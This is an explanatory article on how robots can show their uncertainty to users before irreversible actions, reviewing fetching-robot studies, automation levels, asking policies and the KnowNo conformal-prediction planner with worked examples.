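# How robots can show users their uncertainty before an irreversible action

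## What a robot can show before it acts, and why irreversible actions matter

People give robots instructions much as they give them to each other, in a few words and often with a glance or a pointing finger. Those words frequently fit more than one thing in the room. The robot can guess and start moving, stop and ask, or show its guess before it moves. It can show the guess by shining a light on an object, outlining the object in the user's headset, previewing the motion or displaying its confidence as a percentage on a screen. The user then has a chance to correct or stop the robot, which matters much more when nobody can undo the action afterwards.

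An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take far more effort than asking first. A user might ask a kitchen robot for "the cup" when a red, a blue and a white cup are on the table. If the robot brings the red cup and the user meant the blue one, it can swap them in a few seconds. But the cups might instead hold paint, each a shade that somebody mixed by hand to match a different wall. The user has finished with one shade and asks the robot to rinse out "the cup". Rinsing is irreversible here, because a wrong guess washes away paint that the user still needs.

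### Ambiguity, vagueness and confident error

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating three notions, because some papers treat ambiguity and uncertainty as the same thing while others use the two terms for similar problems. Ambiguity arises when an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as with "the cup" or, in the paper's example, "pick up the apple on the table" when several apples are there. An instruction is vague when it has no sharp boundary, such as a request to clean a table "thoroughly" that doesn't specify how clean it must be. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when a user sends the robot for a toy car under the table and the robot cannot see whether the car is there.

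These kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. In the toy car case, Sun and colleagues would have the robot move and look again, which requires nothing from the user. With three cups, the user has to say which one, but one word is enough. Vagueness is harder to resolve because "thoroughly" has no short list of meanings for a robot to highlight. A request can also combine these problems. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" leaves open both which table and how close.

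Uncertainty is the broadest of these notions. It covers any lack of knowledge about which target, action or outcome is right. An ambiguous request can cause it, and so can a dirty camera lens or a child who may run across the kitchen. Showing candidates on a display helps most when the user has the missing knowledge. For example, the user knows which cup they meant, but they probably can't predict any better than the robot whether the wet handle will slip.

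All of this concerns uncertainty that appears in the robot's own estimates. In *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that errors also occur when predicted accuracy is high, for instance because the user phrased the request misleadingly. Suppose the user has asked for the red cup every morning for a month, and the robot is now 99% confident that they want it again, but today they mean the blue one. A robot that shows candidates only when its confidence is low will show none, and a display that leaves out unlikely candidates will omit the blue cup.

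When a robot is confident but wrong, its own confidence figures don't reveal the error. If the robot lights up its choice before every action, the user may still catch the mistake, but only by comparing that choice with what they had in mind. The user also can't catch mistakes about things the display doesn't show. For example, if the robot has wrongly classified the red cup as empty, a bright outline around the cup doesn't correct the mistake and may even reassure the user.

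### Belief, candidates and feedforward

The robot's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible targets, such as 80% for the red cup, 15% for the blue and 5% for the white. Its confidence in the red cup is then 80%. The candidate set contains the targets that the robot still treats as possible. With a cut-off of 10%, it would contain the red and blue cups. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead uses test data to set the cut-off so that the set includes the right target at a chosen rate. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the robot is right. For example, when the robot's confidence is 80%, it should be right about 80% of the time.

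Feedforward is a cue that comes before an action and shows what the action will be or do. In *Crossing the Bridge over Norman's Gulf of Execution*, Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues (2013) distinguish it from two better-known ideas in interaction design, perceived affordance and feedback. A button's raised shape is a perceived affordance because it suggests that users can press it. The button's label is feedforward because it shows what pressing will do. Whatever the machine displays during or after the press is feedback.

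Their definition concerns the user's own action, so applying it to a robot stretches it. The spoken request replaces the button press, and the robot's movement becomes the result. The fit is looser still because an ordinary button does the same thing each time, while the robot's response to "the cup" depends on a guess that the user cannot see. Still, Vermeulen and colleagues argue that more complex systems have a greater need for feedforward, which fits the robot case reasonably well.

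They also describe two ways feedforward can go wrong. It is hidden when the cue is missing, as with an unlabeled button, and false when the cue is incorrect. A robot that reaches without any signal has hidden feedforward, while one that outlines the red cup and then grasps the blue one gives false feedforward. A confident error fits neither description because the outline correctly shows which cup the robot will grasp, even though it is the wrong cup.

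Once the candidates are visible, the user can disambiguate by giving further input that picks out one of them. *Uncertain Pointer* (Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit techniques, in which the user takes an extra step such as saying "the blue one", from implicit ones, in which the system uses additional signals such as where the user is looking. Implicit techniques interrupt the user less, but they fail when the sensors are noisy or the signals do not reveal the user's intent. In those cases, an explicit technique is safer.

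### Consent, veto and the levels of automation

Showing a candidate doesn't determine what the robot does if the user doesn't respond. Under consent, the robot acts only after the user approves, so it leaves the cup on the table if the user says nothing. Under a veto, the robot takes the cup to the sink unless the user stops it.

Engineers usually classify such arrangements on a scale of automation levels that goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. A ten-level version appears in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard. Level 1, the lowest, is no assistance, and level 10 is a system that acts without human intervention. The middle levels matter most for the cups.

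| Level | What the system does | With the three cups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Outlines all three cups |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Outlines the red and blue cups |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Outlines the red cup and stays still |
| 5 | Acts upon approval (consent) | Outlines the red cup and waits for a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto | Outlines the red cup, waits three seconds, then reaches |
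| 7 | Acts, then informs the user | Takes the red cup and reports it afterwards |

Real systems mix the rungs. A robot that outlines two cups and fetches whichever one the user names combines level 3 with level 5.

For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. Read literally, that limits automation to level 4, where the machine suggests an action and a person carries it out. An air traffic controller can work that way, but that doesn't work for someone who uses a robot arm because they cannot lift a cup. They need at least the next level, consent, where the robot acts once they approve.

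A robot that acts unless the user vetoes it depends much more on the user's attention than one that waits for consent. The University of York notes in its guidance on human control that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. A three-second veto window is of little use to someone facing the stove. People also get worse at monitoring over time. The FAA cites studies that found this decline in both experts and novices, in realistic simulations and in actual operations, and adds that faint signals take more effort to detect.

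Requiring consent works better when the user has looked away, because the robot doesn't act without an answer. Its weakness is that a user may approve without looking. The FAA uses the term "automation bias" for the habit of relying on an automated aid as a shortcut, and one form of it is accepting a machine's decision without cross-checking it.

### When to act and when to show

Asking before every action would be safe but very tiresome. A small calculation shows when the robot should ask. Suppose that showing the candidates takes 4 seconds, including the time the user needs to look and answer, and assume for now that the answer always identifies the right one. The robot is 95% sure that the user wants the red cup.

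If the user only wants a drink, a wrong pick wastes 10 seconds. The robot will be wrong 5% of the time, so acting at once wastes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 seconds on average. Showing its uncertainty first takes 4 seconds every time, so the robot should act at once.

If the task is to rinse out the cup, a wrong pick destroys paint that takes 300 seconds to mix again. Acting at once now loses 0.05 × 300 = 15 seconds on average, while showing still loses 4, so the robot should show. Its confidence is the same in both cases, and only the time lost to a mistake has changed.

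In general, let *p* be the confidence in the leading candidate, *C* the cost of a wrong act and *s* the cost of showing. The robot should show its candidates when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *s*.

At 95% confidence and 4 seconds per display, showing the candidates and acting without showing them waste the same time on average if a mistake wastes 4 / 0.05 = 80 seconds. More generally, the two are equal when the robot's confidence is 1 − *s*/*C*, where *s* is the display time and *C* is the time wasted by a mistake. The robot should therefore show its candidates for the drink if its confidence is below 60%, and for the paint if it is below roughly 98.7%.

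Common design advice leaves out this dependence on stakes. Microsoft's *Pattern 10A*, a published guideline for AI products, has designers choose an uncertainty threshold for asking the user a question, and suggests not interrupting when confidence is high enough. This is sensible but incomplete. A kitchen robot with a single threshold of 90% would rinse out the paint without a signal at 95% confidence, and at 80% it would delay the drink for a check that causes twice the trouble it prevents.

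The rule first assumes that the robot's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the robot reports 99% confidence in the paint case when its true success rate is 95%. It calculates that acting immediately will lose 3 seconds on average, less than the 4 seconds needed to show its uncertainty, so it acts. The true average loss is 15 seconds, so overconfidence leads the robot to skip the display when using it would have saved time.

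A second assumption is that the user notices a wrong candidate and answers correctly. If users catch a fraction *d* of the robot's wrong picks, the display saves only *d* × (1 − *p*) × *C*. In the paint example, the display still saves time overall if users catch more than about 27% of the wrong picks, which seems easy to achieve. If they catch half, the expected loss is 11.5 seconds (4 for the display and 7.5 for uncaught errors), compared with 15 for acting at once.

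But users can also misread the display and redirect the robot from the right cup to a wrong one. If this happens in 2% of the cases where the robot has chosen correctly, it adds 0.95 × 0.02 × 300 = 5.7 seconds, for a total of 17.2, and the display does more harm than good. Even a low rate of these mistakes matters because the robot's first choice is right 95% of the time, so users have far more chances to spoil a correct pick than to fix a wrong one.

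At 95% confidence, nineteen displays in twenty only confirm what the robot was about to do, which could make users less attentive. The FAA says that people come to ignore, mistrust or turn off alarms that are seldom real. A candidate display is not an alarm, but users would probably stop studying it closely after a hundred correct outlines in a row. Showing it too often may therefore lower *d* when the robot is wrong.

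The last assumption, that the robot's designer knows how bad a mistake would be, is less demanding than it sounds. At 95% confidence, the designer only needs to judge whether a mistake is worse than losing 80 seconds of the user's time, not exactly how many seconds a scalded hand is worth. That is easy to judge for a scald or the loss of a grandmother's cup. Cases are harder when the robot misjudges what kind of action it is about to take, for example because its camera has classified the paint as dirty water.

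### The claim from 2026

Tsai and colleagues describe markers for augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on the real scene. One type of marker varies in size, opacity or colour, or shows a percentage, according to the system's confidence in each object. They suggest that such markers could signal confidence "before the robot commits to costly or irreversible actions", and claim that this improves transparency and makes collaboration between people and robots more efficient.

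They proposed this use as an additional example in their discussion but did not test it. Their two experiments, in which 60 and 40 people counted or picked out marked objects in mock-up videos, involved no robot. They illustrate the idea with two imagined scenes. In one, a user tells a robot to put a plant beside a pot, and labelled outlines mark the several places where it would fit. In the other, a user with full hands asks for a tool by looking towards a drawer. The largest marker appears on the wrong tool, and the user notices and shifts their gaze. The second scene assumes that the user notices the error, but whether a display is worth its time depends on how likely the user is to notice (*d*).

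Tsai and colleagues also concede that better AI models may remove some of the need, since a model that follows the task could infer the right tool by itself. They expect ambiguous wording to remain a problem, along with requests that depend on a user's history or intentions. The three cups of paint are an example of the second problem, because only the user knows which wall is finished.

Testing the claim requires comparing people who use the display with people who do the same task without it, and preferably with a third group whose robot asks aloud, "red or blue?", since a spoken question may prevent just as many mistakes. The most direct evidence is the number of wrong actions the robot completes in each group, including those where the user overrode a correct choice. The study should time the whole task, including repairs, because a display that adds 4 seconds to each request can still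 shorten an afternoon's work. Timing only the user's answer would miss that saving. Workload, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, also matters because people soon stop looking at a display that exhausts them.

Transparency should be tested separately, by measuring how well users can tell what the robot believes and will do. An experimenter can stop the robot before it moves and ask users which cup it is about to take. Ratings of how clear the display felt are weaker evidence, since a person can find a display clear and still misread it. Trust is the easiest of these measures to misinterpret, because a display that makes people trust the robot more is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. Users' trust should match the robot's reliability, so that they let it proceed when it has chosen the right cup and step in when it has chosen the wrong one.

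## Fetching robots that highlight the object they may pick

Fetching is a convenient task for testing whether a display helps. A person asks for something on a table, several objects fit the request, and the robot must choose one before picking anything up. Researchers have tried two designs. In one, the robot highlights every object that fits the request and the person narrows the set down. In the other, the robot indicates only its best guess and asks "this one?"

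### Highlighting every block that fits

In *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sibirtseva, Karaoguz and colleagues (2018) built a system in which YuMi, a two-armed ABB robot, picks up Lego blocks from a table. The user describes a block by colour and shape, and the system highlights every block that matches. If several match, it waits for more detail. For example, a user who says "the red one" and sees three blocks light up knows to add a shape. If the remaining blocks are identical, the system displays numbers beside them. Once only one block fits, the robot picks it up.

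This system represents uncertainty as the set of highlighted blocks that still match the user's words, and doesn't compute how probable each one is. That is enough for an ambiguous request, but it gives little protection when only one block matches and it is the wrong one. If a user who wants the red cylinder says "red cube", and the table holds one red cube, the robot highlights the cube and immediately goes to pick it up.

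Twenty-nine people each tried three displays. A monitor beside the table showed an overhead video with the highlights drawn on it, a projector lit up the blocks themselves, and a HoloLens headset drew the highlights in the wearer's view. With each display, participants asked the robot for eight blocks, and the robot asked for seven by highlighting them. A person extracted the colour and shape words from the participants' speech because speech recognition had garbled too many descriptions in a pilot.

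| Display | Errors per 100 turns | Could observe the robot's behaviour (1–7) | Display interfered (1–7) | Engagement (1–7) | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 2 | 6.07 | 3.45 | 4.25 | 1 |
| Projector | 1 | 6.48 | 1.86 | 4.25 | 25 |
| Headset | 4 | 5.62 | 4.03 | 4.89 | 3 |

Sibirtseva and colleagues report that participants made significantly fewer errors with the projector than with the headset, a difference of three errors per hundred turns. The paper gives a p-value of 1.0 for this claim, presumably a misprint. Participants made an error when they described the wrong block or picked up a different block from the one the robot had requested. The robot's grasping failures didn't count.

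They attribute the headset's errors mainly to its narrow field of view, which sometimes made participants lose track of the whole table. The projector didn't have this limit, and people using it didn't have to wear anything or check a second screen. Participants also found the headset heavy and had no chance to practise with it beforehand.

The task suited the projector, though, because the table was flat and the blocks rarely hid one another. A projector also has to be permanently installed above the workspace, so the researchers recommend the headset for a mobile robot that fetches things around a building.

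Request times, measured from the user's description until the system settled on a block, did not differ significantly between displays. Participants averaged 20.6 seconds in their first round and 14.4 in their third, whichever display they used. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the displays are equally fast. The degrees of freedom reported for the time test (2 and 14) fit a sample of eight people, while a sample of 29 would give 2 and 56.

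In this study, transparency means participants' own ratings of how well they could observe the robot's behaviour. The study didn't test whether participants could tell which blocks the robot was considering. Every condition had highlights, so the experiment can't show whether highlights work better than a spoken question.

*Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak, 2016) describes an experiment in which 20 people gave household commands to a robot. The robot always repeated its interpretation aloud, pointed at the target and asked for confirmation. The researchers then added a screen showing the objects the robot had detected, the words it had heard and the command it had inferred. With the screen, participants' commands were more accurate and took less time.

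Some of that benefit came from finding out why the robot failed. One participant discovered that it had misheard "dust" as "does" and so missed the verb. The gains disappeared when the researchers took the screen away, and a virtual-reality headset showing the same information helped less than the screen.

The speech-and-gesture session always came first, so separating the screen's effect from the effect of practice required assuming that people learned at a constant rate. Eleven people liked the screen best, while eight preferred the robot without any display.

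### How a robot decides whether to ask

A robot that asks about one object at a time must decide which object to ask about and whether the question is worth the delay. *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) presents a model for making both decisions. *Mixed Reality as a Bidirectional Communication Interface for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) extends it to eye gaze and headset highlights. Both models are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a standard method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the item the person wants.

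The robot keeps a belief over all the items on the table and updates it whenever the person speaks, looks somewhere or points. For each item, it calculates how probable that evidence would be if the person wanted that item. It multiplies the result by its old belief and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1:

new belief in item *i* ∝ old belief in *i* × P(speech | *i*) × P(gaze | *i*) × P(pointing | *i*)

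The speech term depends on how many of the person's words fit each item. "Marker" fits every marker equally, so it doesn't help the robot choose between two markers. For gaze and pointing, the model compares the observed direction with each item's direction and represents the errors with a bell curve. In the 2020 version, the curve's standard deviation is 0.02 radians for gaze and 0.06 for pointing, or about 4 and 12 centimetres at two metres.

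Two identical red markers in that experiment lay 10 centimetres apart on a table two metres from the user, which puts them roughly 0.05 radians apart. Suppose the user says "the marker", the robot has already ruled out everything else, and its belief is 50% for each of the two. The user's arm then lines up exactly with the left marker. If they want that one, their pointing error is zero, and if they want the right one it is 0.05 radians. The evidence is therefore

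exp(0.05² / (2 × 0.06²)) ≈ 1.41

times as probable if they want the left marker. The belief moves to 1.41 / (1.41 + 1), or about 59%, for the left marker and 41% for the right. Even perfectly aimed pointing leaves the robot close to guessing.

Gaze is much more informative in this model. A single reading exactly on the left marker multiplies the odds by another 23 and raises the belief to 97%. But this assumes that people look at the object they want. Sibirtseva, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2019) note in *Exploring Temporal Dependencies in Multimodal Referring Expressions with Mixed Reality* that people in their earlier experiment often looked at each other, or looked ahead to the next object while still describing the previous one. Such a glance could make the robot confident in the wrong marker.

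After each update the robot chooses an action. It can wait for more evidence, pick an item, or ask about one by looking at it, pointing to it or highlighting it in the user's headset. Picking ends the interaction, with a large reward for the right item and a large penalty for the wrong one. Asking also carries a penalty, which is highest for pointing because the arm has to move. Looking is quicker, but people struggle to tell which of two neighbouring items a robot is facing. Highlighting identifies an item as clearly as pointing does and has a lower penalty than pointing or looking. Waiting has the lowest penalty.

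Rosen and colleagues rank these penalties but don't give their sizes. The 2017 model assigns rewards of +10 for a correct pick, −12.5 for a wrong one, −6 for pointing and asking "this one?", and −1 for waiting. It also assumes that 99% of answers are truthful and correctly heard.

If the robot is 59% sure that the user wants the left marker, picking it at once is worth 0.59 × 10 − 0.41 × 12.5 ≈ 0.8 on average. If it asks first and follows the answer, it will be right 99% of the time, which is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 12.5 − 6 ≈ 3.8, so it should ask. A "yes" raises its belief in the left marker to 99.3%, and it picks that marker.

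Picking immediately and showing the candidate first are equally good when the robot is about 72% sure it has identified the right object. Above that, it should pick without asking. This applies the rule from the previous section, with a difference of 22.5 between a right and a wrong pick and a penalty of 6 for showing the candidate. The actual planner also considers waiting, which is worthwhile if the user is likely to speak or gesture again soon.

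The robot should ask more often when the penalty for asking is smaller. If the penalty for a highlight were 2 instead of 6, the confidence threshold below which the robot should ask would rise from 72% to 90%. A smaller penalty therefore lets the robot check more of its guesses, which can improve both accuracy and speed.

Whitney and colleagues tested their model, which asks selectively, with 16 people and six items: two bowls, two markers and two spoons. They compared it with a robot that never asked and one that asked at least once and kept asking until it was 95% confident. When identical items lay side by side, the selective robot was 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked and about a second faster than the one that always asked. When the items were far apart, all three robots were right more than 97% of the time, and the selective robot was 3.28 seconds faster than the one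 that always asked.

The robot that always asked was no more accurate, even with the items close together. Its speech recogniser sometimes misrecognised "yes" as "hand", so each extra question added a chance of error. Six of the 16 participants wrongly thought that the robot could interpret phrases such as "to the left of". A question shows users which item the robot is considering, but not which of their words it based that choice on.

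### Headset highlights against a moving arm

In the 2020 experiment, Rosen and colleagues assigned 80 people to three groups to compare a robot's use of gestures and highlights to ask questions. The first group's robot never asked and waited until it was confident enough to pick. The second group's robot could ask by looking or pointing, and the third group's could ask by placing a virtual sphere over an item. Everyone wore the headset, which also tracked their eyes.

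The table held three identical red markers, two identical glasses and a rubber duck. Each participant made 18 requests, three for each item, using speech, gestures and gaze. The clock started when the robot heard the user speak and stopped when the robot picked an item.

| Robot's questions | Accuracy | Mean time | Usability (0–100) | Trust (0–7) | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .72 | 7.59 s | 65.74 | 4.45 | 29.88 |
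| Physical (looking or pointing) | .82 | 8.10 s | 73.27 | 4.90 | 24.13 |
| Headset highlight | .93 | 5.07 s | 76.76 | 5.40 | 19.01 |

Out of 18 requests, the robot failed on about five without questions, three with physical questions and one with highlights. The advantage of highlights over physical questions was statistically significant for both accuracy and time. The robot with highlights was 1.6 times as fast (8.10 divided by 5.07), or 60% faster, and took 37% less time per request. The abstract reports this ratio as "a speedup of 160%".

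Taken together, the two groups whose robots asked questions were more accurate than the group without questions, but not significantly faster (*p* = .14). The physical robot's slow movements offset much of the time that highlights saved.

These times leave out the work of correcting a mistake, which makes the robot without questions look better than it would in a kitchen. If each failure takes *R* seconds to correct, the average time is 7.59 + 0.28*R* without questions and 8.10 + 0.18*R* with physical questions. Physical questions are therefore faster on average when a failure takes more than about 5 seconds to correct, and walking back to swap a cup could easily take longer than that. Highlights save time however long a failure takes to correct.

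Rosen and colleagues also counted a request as an error if the robot had not picked anything after 30 seconds, so an accuracy of .72 doesn't mean that the robot chose the wrong item 28% of the time. In some of those failures, it may have kept waiting for evidence that never came. This distinction matters a great deal when the action is irreversible, because a robot that hesitates for 30 seconds in front of three cups of paint annoys the user but leaves the paint unused.

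Participants whose robot asked questions rated it higher on usability and trust, and reported less workload, than those whose robot never asked. The headset averages were better than the physical ones on all three scales, but none of the differences was significant. The study didn't measure transparency directly, for example by asking people which item the robot was about to pick. Trust was higher where accuracy was higher, so the participants had some reason for it.

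The highlights may have helped because they were quicker to show and easier to read than a turn of the head, and because their lower penalty in the planner changed when the robot asked questions. The comparison is therefore between two complete systems, each with its own policy for asking questions, and does not isolate the effect of what the user sees.

The headset's success here is also consistent with its poor results with the Lego blocks. There it lost to a projector, while here it was compared with a moving arm and a silent robot. Rosen and colleagues left projectors out because those systems cannot track the user's eyes. The headsets were also different models, and a narrow field of view is less of a problem for a single sphere over one item than for highlights scattered across a table.

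### One guess at a time, or all of them at once

Neither experiment compared highlighting one object with highlighting all of them. Which works better probably depends most on the number of candidates. With *n* equally likely items and answers that are always right, a robot that asks "this one?" about one item at a time needs (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2) / (2*n*) questions on average, which is 1 for two items, 1.7 for three and 3.3 for six. A robot that numbers all its candidates needs one answer however many there are. Sibirtseva and colleagues objected in 2018 that the pointing robot's method would be infeasible with a larger number of objects.

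But the robot's belief is rarely spread evenly across the candidates. If it gives 80% to one marker and 5% to each of four others, its first question will usually be enough, and highlighting the other four would mostly add clutter. A yes-or-no question is also easy to answer. With six numbered glasses, the user has to find the right one, read its number and say it clearly, and the speech recogniser has to transcribe it correctly. The Lego experiment avoided speech-recognition errors by having a person listen instead.

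The 2019 follow-up to the Lego experiment gives an idea of how much repeated guessing can achieve. The headset showed a single guess by drawing a white cylinder around a block and previewing the arm's movement, and the participant confirmed or rejected the guess. A hidden human operator made the guesses while 30 people completed 600 requests. Sibirtseva and colleagues then ran their software on the recordings to see how well it would have done in the operator's place.

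The best version, which learned how each person timed their words, gestures and head movements, chose the right block on its first attempt 77% of the time. When it could rule out a rejected block and try again, it reached 89%, but it needed an average of 2.6 guesses per request, and the mean decision time rose from 13.4 to 18.9 seconds. The software worked on recordings, so these figures don't show how patient users would be with repeated guesses.

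*Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (2022) replaces the fixed "this one?" with questions about attributes such as colour or location, which can reduce the number of turns. If two of four candidate cups are blue, asking "the blue one?" rules out two cups whether the answer is yes or no. The most informative question may be awkward to answer, so *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) weighs how much a question would reveal against how easily people can answer it.

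The robot must also be able to use an answer that goes beyond yes or no. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared several methods on a real robot arm, with one trial per method in each of nine scenes. In one scene, a robot that checked candidates one at a time asked about a medicine package by describing its appearance. The user replied that they wanted the digestive medicine, naming it, but the robot repeated the same question, which added an unnecessary turn before it found the right package.

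The trials also included items outside the camera's initial view. The robot could identify these by moving the camera, but not by asking about the objects it could already see. Highlighting is also limited to objects the robot has seen. If the user wants the blue cup and it is behind the kettle, a robot that highlights every visible cup will leave it out, and the user may assume there are no other cups.

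More capable robot models still benefit from the user's help. In real picking tests, *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) found that letting a user mark a point on the target gave the largest improvements with unfamiliar objects and with several identical ones. In the example of the two red markers, the robot can't work out from the word "marker" which one the person has in mind, however well it reasons.

### Asking for approval each time

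In the two POMDP models, the robot asks only when the expected benefit of an answer outweighs the penalty for asking. In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025) tested a robot that asks for approval before every fetch. Twenty-four people wearing a HoloLens 2 each built a small block structure with a robot arm. The pillars were beside the participant, and the bridges and triangles were on the robot's side. If the participant looked at a piece for about 600 milliseconds, the system treated this as a request, and if the piece was a bridge or a triangle, the arm pushed it towards them.

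Each participant tried three versions. The low-information version played only a sound when the system identified a piece. The middle version also displayed the name of the object the participant was looking at and a hologram of the identified piece. In both of these versions, the arm set off immediately. The high-information version added "accept" and "reject" buttons for the robot's pieces, and the arm stayed still until the participant had looked at "accept" for two seconds. This version required consent, which is level 5 on the automation scale. The middle version is closer to level 7, where the system acts and informs the user.

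The middle version worked best. Participants took 11.4 seconds between placing one piece and the next, compared with 16.1 when they had to approve the robot's actions. They rated their understanding of the situation, the study's measure of transparency, at 6.7 with the middle version, 6.3 with approval and 5.3 with sound alone. In interviews, eight people preferred the middle version, three preferred the approval version and none preferred sound alone.

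Showing people what the system had identified therefore seems to have improved their understanding more than giving them a button did. With sound alone, they knew that the system had identified something but not what it was. Seventeen of the 24 people expressed distrust of the sound-only version.

Approval added about 4.7 seconds per piece, although users had to look at the button for only two seconds, and only for the robot's pieces. Only 1.8 seconds of the delay came after the system had identified the piece, so looking at the button doesn't fully explain it. The delay is long for this task. If the robot misread one request in ten, approval would save time only when each mistake wasted more than about 47 seconds.

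Ten participants called the prompt unnecessary for building with blocks, but when the researchers asked about dangerous work, every comment on the prompt was positive. These positive comments fit the suggestion by Tsai and colleagues that a robot could signal its confidence before costly or irreversible actions. However, the comments are only predictions, since no participant did anything dangerous with the robot.

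### What a wrong pick cost

No participant in these fetching experiments could lose anything that mattered to them.

| Study | What happened after a wrong choice | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sibirtseva and colleagues (2018) | The robot put the wrong Lego block in a side bin | Yes, by taking it out again |
| Whitney and colleagues (2017) | The robot announced the wrong item and the trial ended | Not within the trial, but nothing was lost |
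| Sibirtseva and colleagues (2019) | The headset marked the wrong block | Yes, by rejecting the guess before the robot moved |
| Rosen and colleagues (2020) | The robot picked the wrong item and the trial ended | Not within the trial, but nothing was lost |
| San Martin and colleagues (2025) | The arm pushed an unwanted piece towards the user | Yes, by looking at another piece; the unwanted one stayed available for later |

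In the two POMDP models, a pick ends the interaction and the robot cannot go back, so the models represent an irreversible action more closely than the experiments do. But the penalty for a wrong pick was set for a harmless task. Whitney and colleagues started from the number of seconds each action takes and adjusted the values until the robot was fast and accurate at handing over bowls, markers and spoons.

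With those values, a robot that was 75% sure which cup to rinse out would go ahead without asking, and it would destroy the wrong paint one time in four. If the penalty for a wrong pick were ten times as large, it would ask whenever its confidence was below about 95%. The penalty is easy to change, but the robot also has to recognise that rinsing out a cup calls for the larger penalty and fetching one does not. None of these systems makes that distinction, because they only fetch objects.

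## A language-model planner that asks when several actions fit the request

The fetching robots only had to choose which of a few objects to pick up. A household robot may be told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The request fits both, but the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, a planner that uses a large language model and asks the user when more than one action still seems plausible.

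Some earlier language-model planners also asked questions, but their designers had to adjust the prompts carefully to stop them from asking too often. KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which actions are plausible, so the designer can choose a success rate in advance and get a statistical guarantee for it. Other researchers have since extended the method, mainly to reduce needless questions or to handle failures that the original guarantee doesn't cover.

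### How KnowNo decides whether to ask

KnowNo gives the language model a text description of the scene and the request, and the model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick the right letter and uses the probability the model gives each letter as that option's score. KnowNo scores single letters because a language model's probability for a whole sentence depends heavily on the sentence's length.

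A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model is right 80% of the time, so KnowNo needs examples to set its cut-off. The designer collects *N* requests like those the robot will receive, and a person marks the right option for each. For every example, the software calculates the shortfall, which is 1 minus the score of the right option. The shortfall is large when the model gave the right option a low score. If the designer accepts a failure rate of ε, then

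*q* = the *k*-th smallest shortfall, where *k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

and the candidate set for a new request is

every option whose score is at least 1 − *q*.

If the set contains one option, KnowNo has the robot carry it out without signalling the user first. If several remain, the robot is unsure, so it lists them in a question and waits for the user to pick one. A user who wants option E tells the robot what to do instead, and a user who finds the right option missing halts the robot.

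### A worked calibration

In this invented example, a designer has nine example requests and wants the right option to be in the candidate set 80% of the time. The right options scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.74, 0.63, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.12, so their shortfalls from 1 run from 0.05 to 0.88. *k* is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth smallest shortfall is 0.69, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31.

For a 90% target, *k* is 9. The ninth smallest shortfall is 0.88, so the cut-off drops to 0.12. The user now asks the robot to place the bowl in the microwave.

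| Option | Invented score | In the set at an 80% target? | In the set at a 90% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.25 | No | Yes |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| C. Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.09 | No | No |
| D. Move the bowl to the sink | 0.04 | No | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.07 | No | No |

With the 90% success target, the robot asks whether the user means the plastic bowl or the metal one. With the 80% target, the metal bowl is the only option left, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. The guarantee still holds, because an 80% target allows one failure in five.

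The guarantee holds because the new request comes from the same source as the nine examples, so its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. Eight times in ten, it will be one of the eight smallest, in which case the right option passes the cut-off.

The guarantee holds even when the language model's scores are poor, but the robot then has to ask the user for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B whatever the options were. KnowNo still met an 85% target, but it needed help with 86% of requests, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

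For tasks with several steps, KnowNo gives each example task the lowest score among its correct steps, then uses those scores to calculate a cut-off that covers the whole sequence. If the cut-off covered each step separately, a robot that was right 90% of the time at each of three independent steps would complete only 73% of its tasks.

### How often it succeeded and how often it asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. A robot arm sorted toy food to match a simulated person's preferences, but the planner had been given only some of them. A mobile robot in an office kitchen put things into drawers, bins and a microwave. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their scores add up to a chosen total.

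| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
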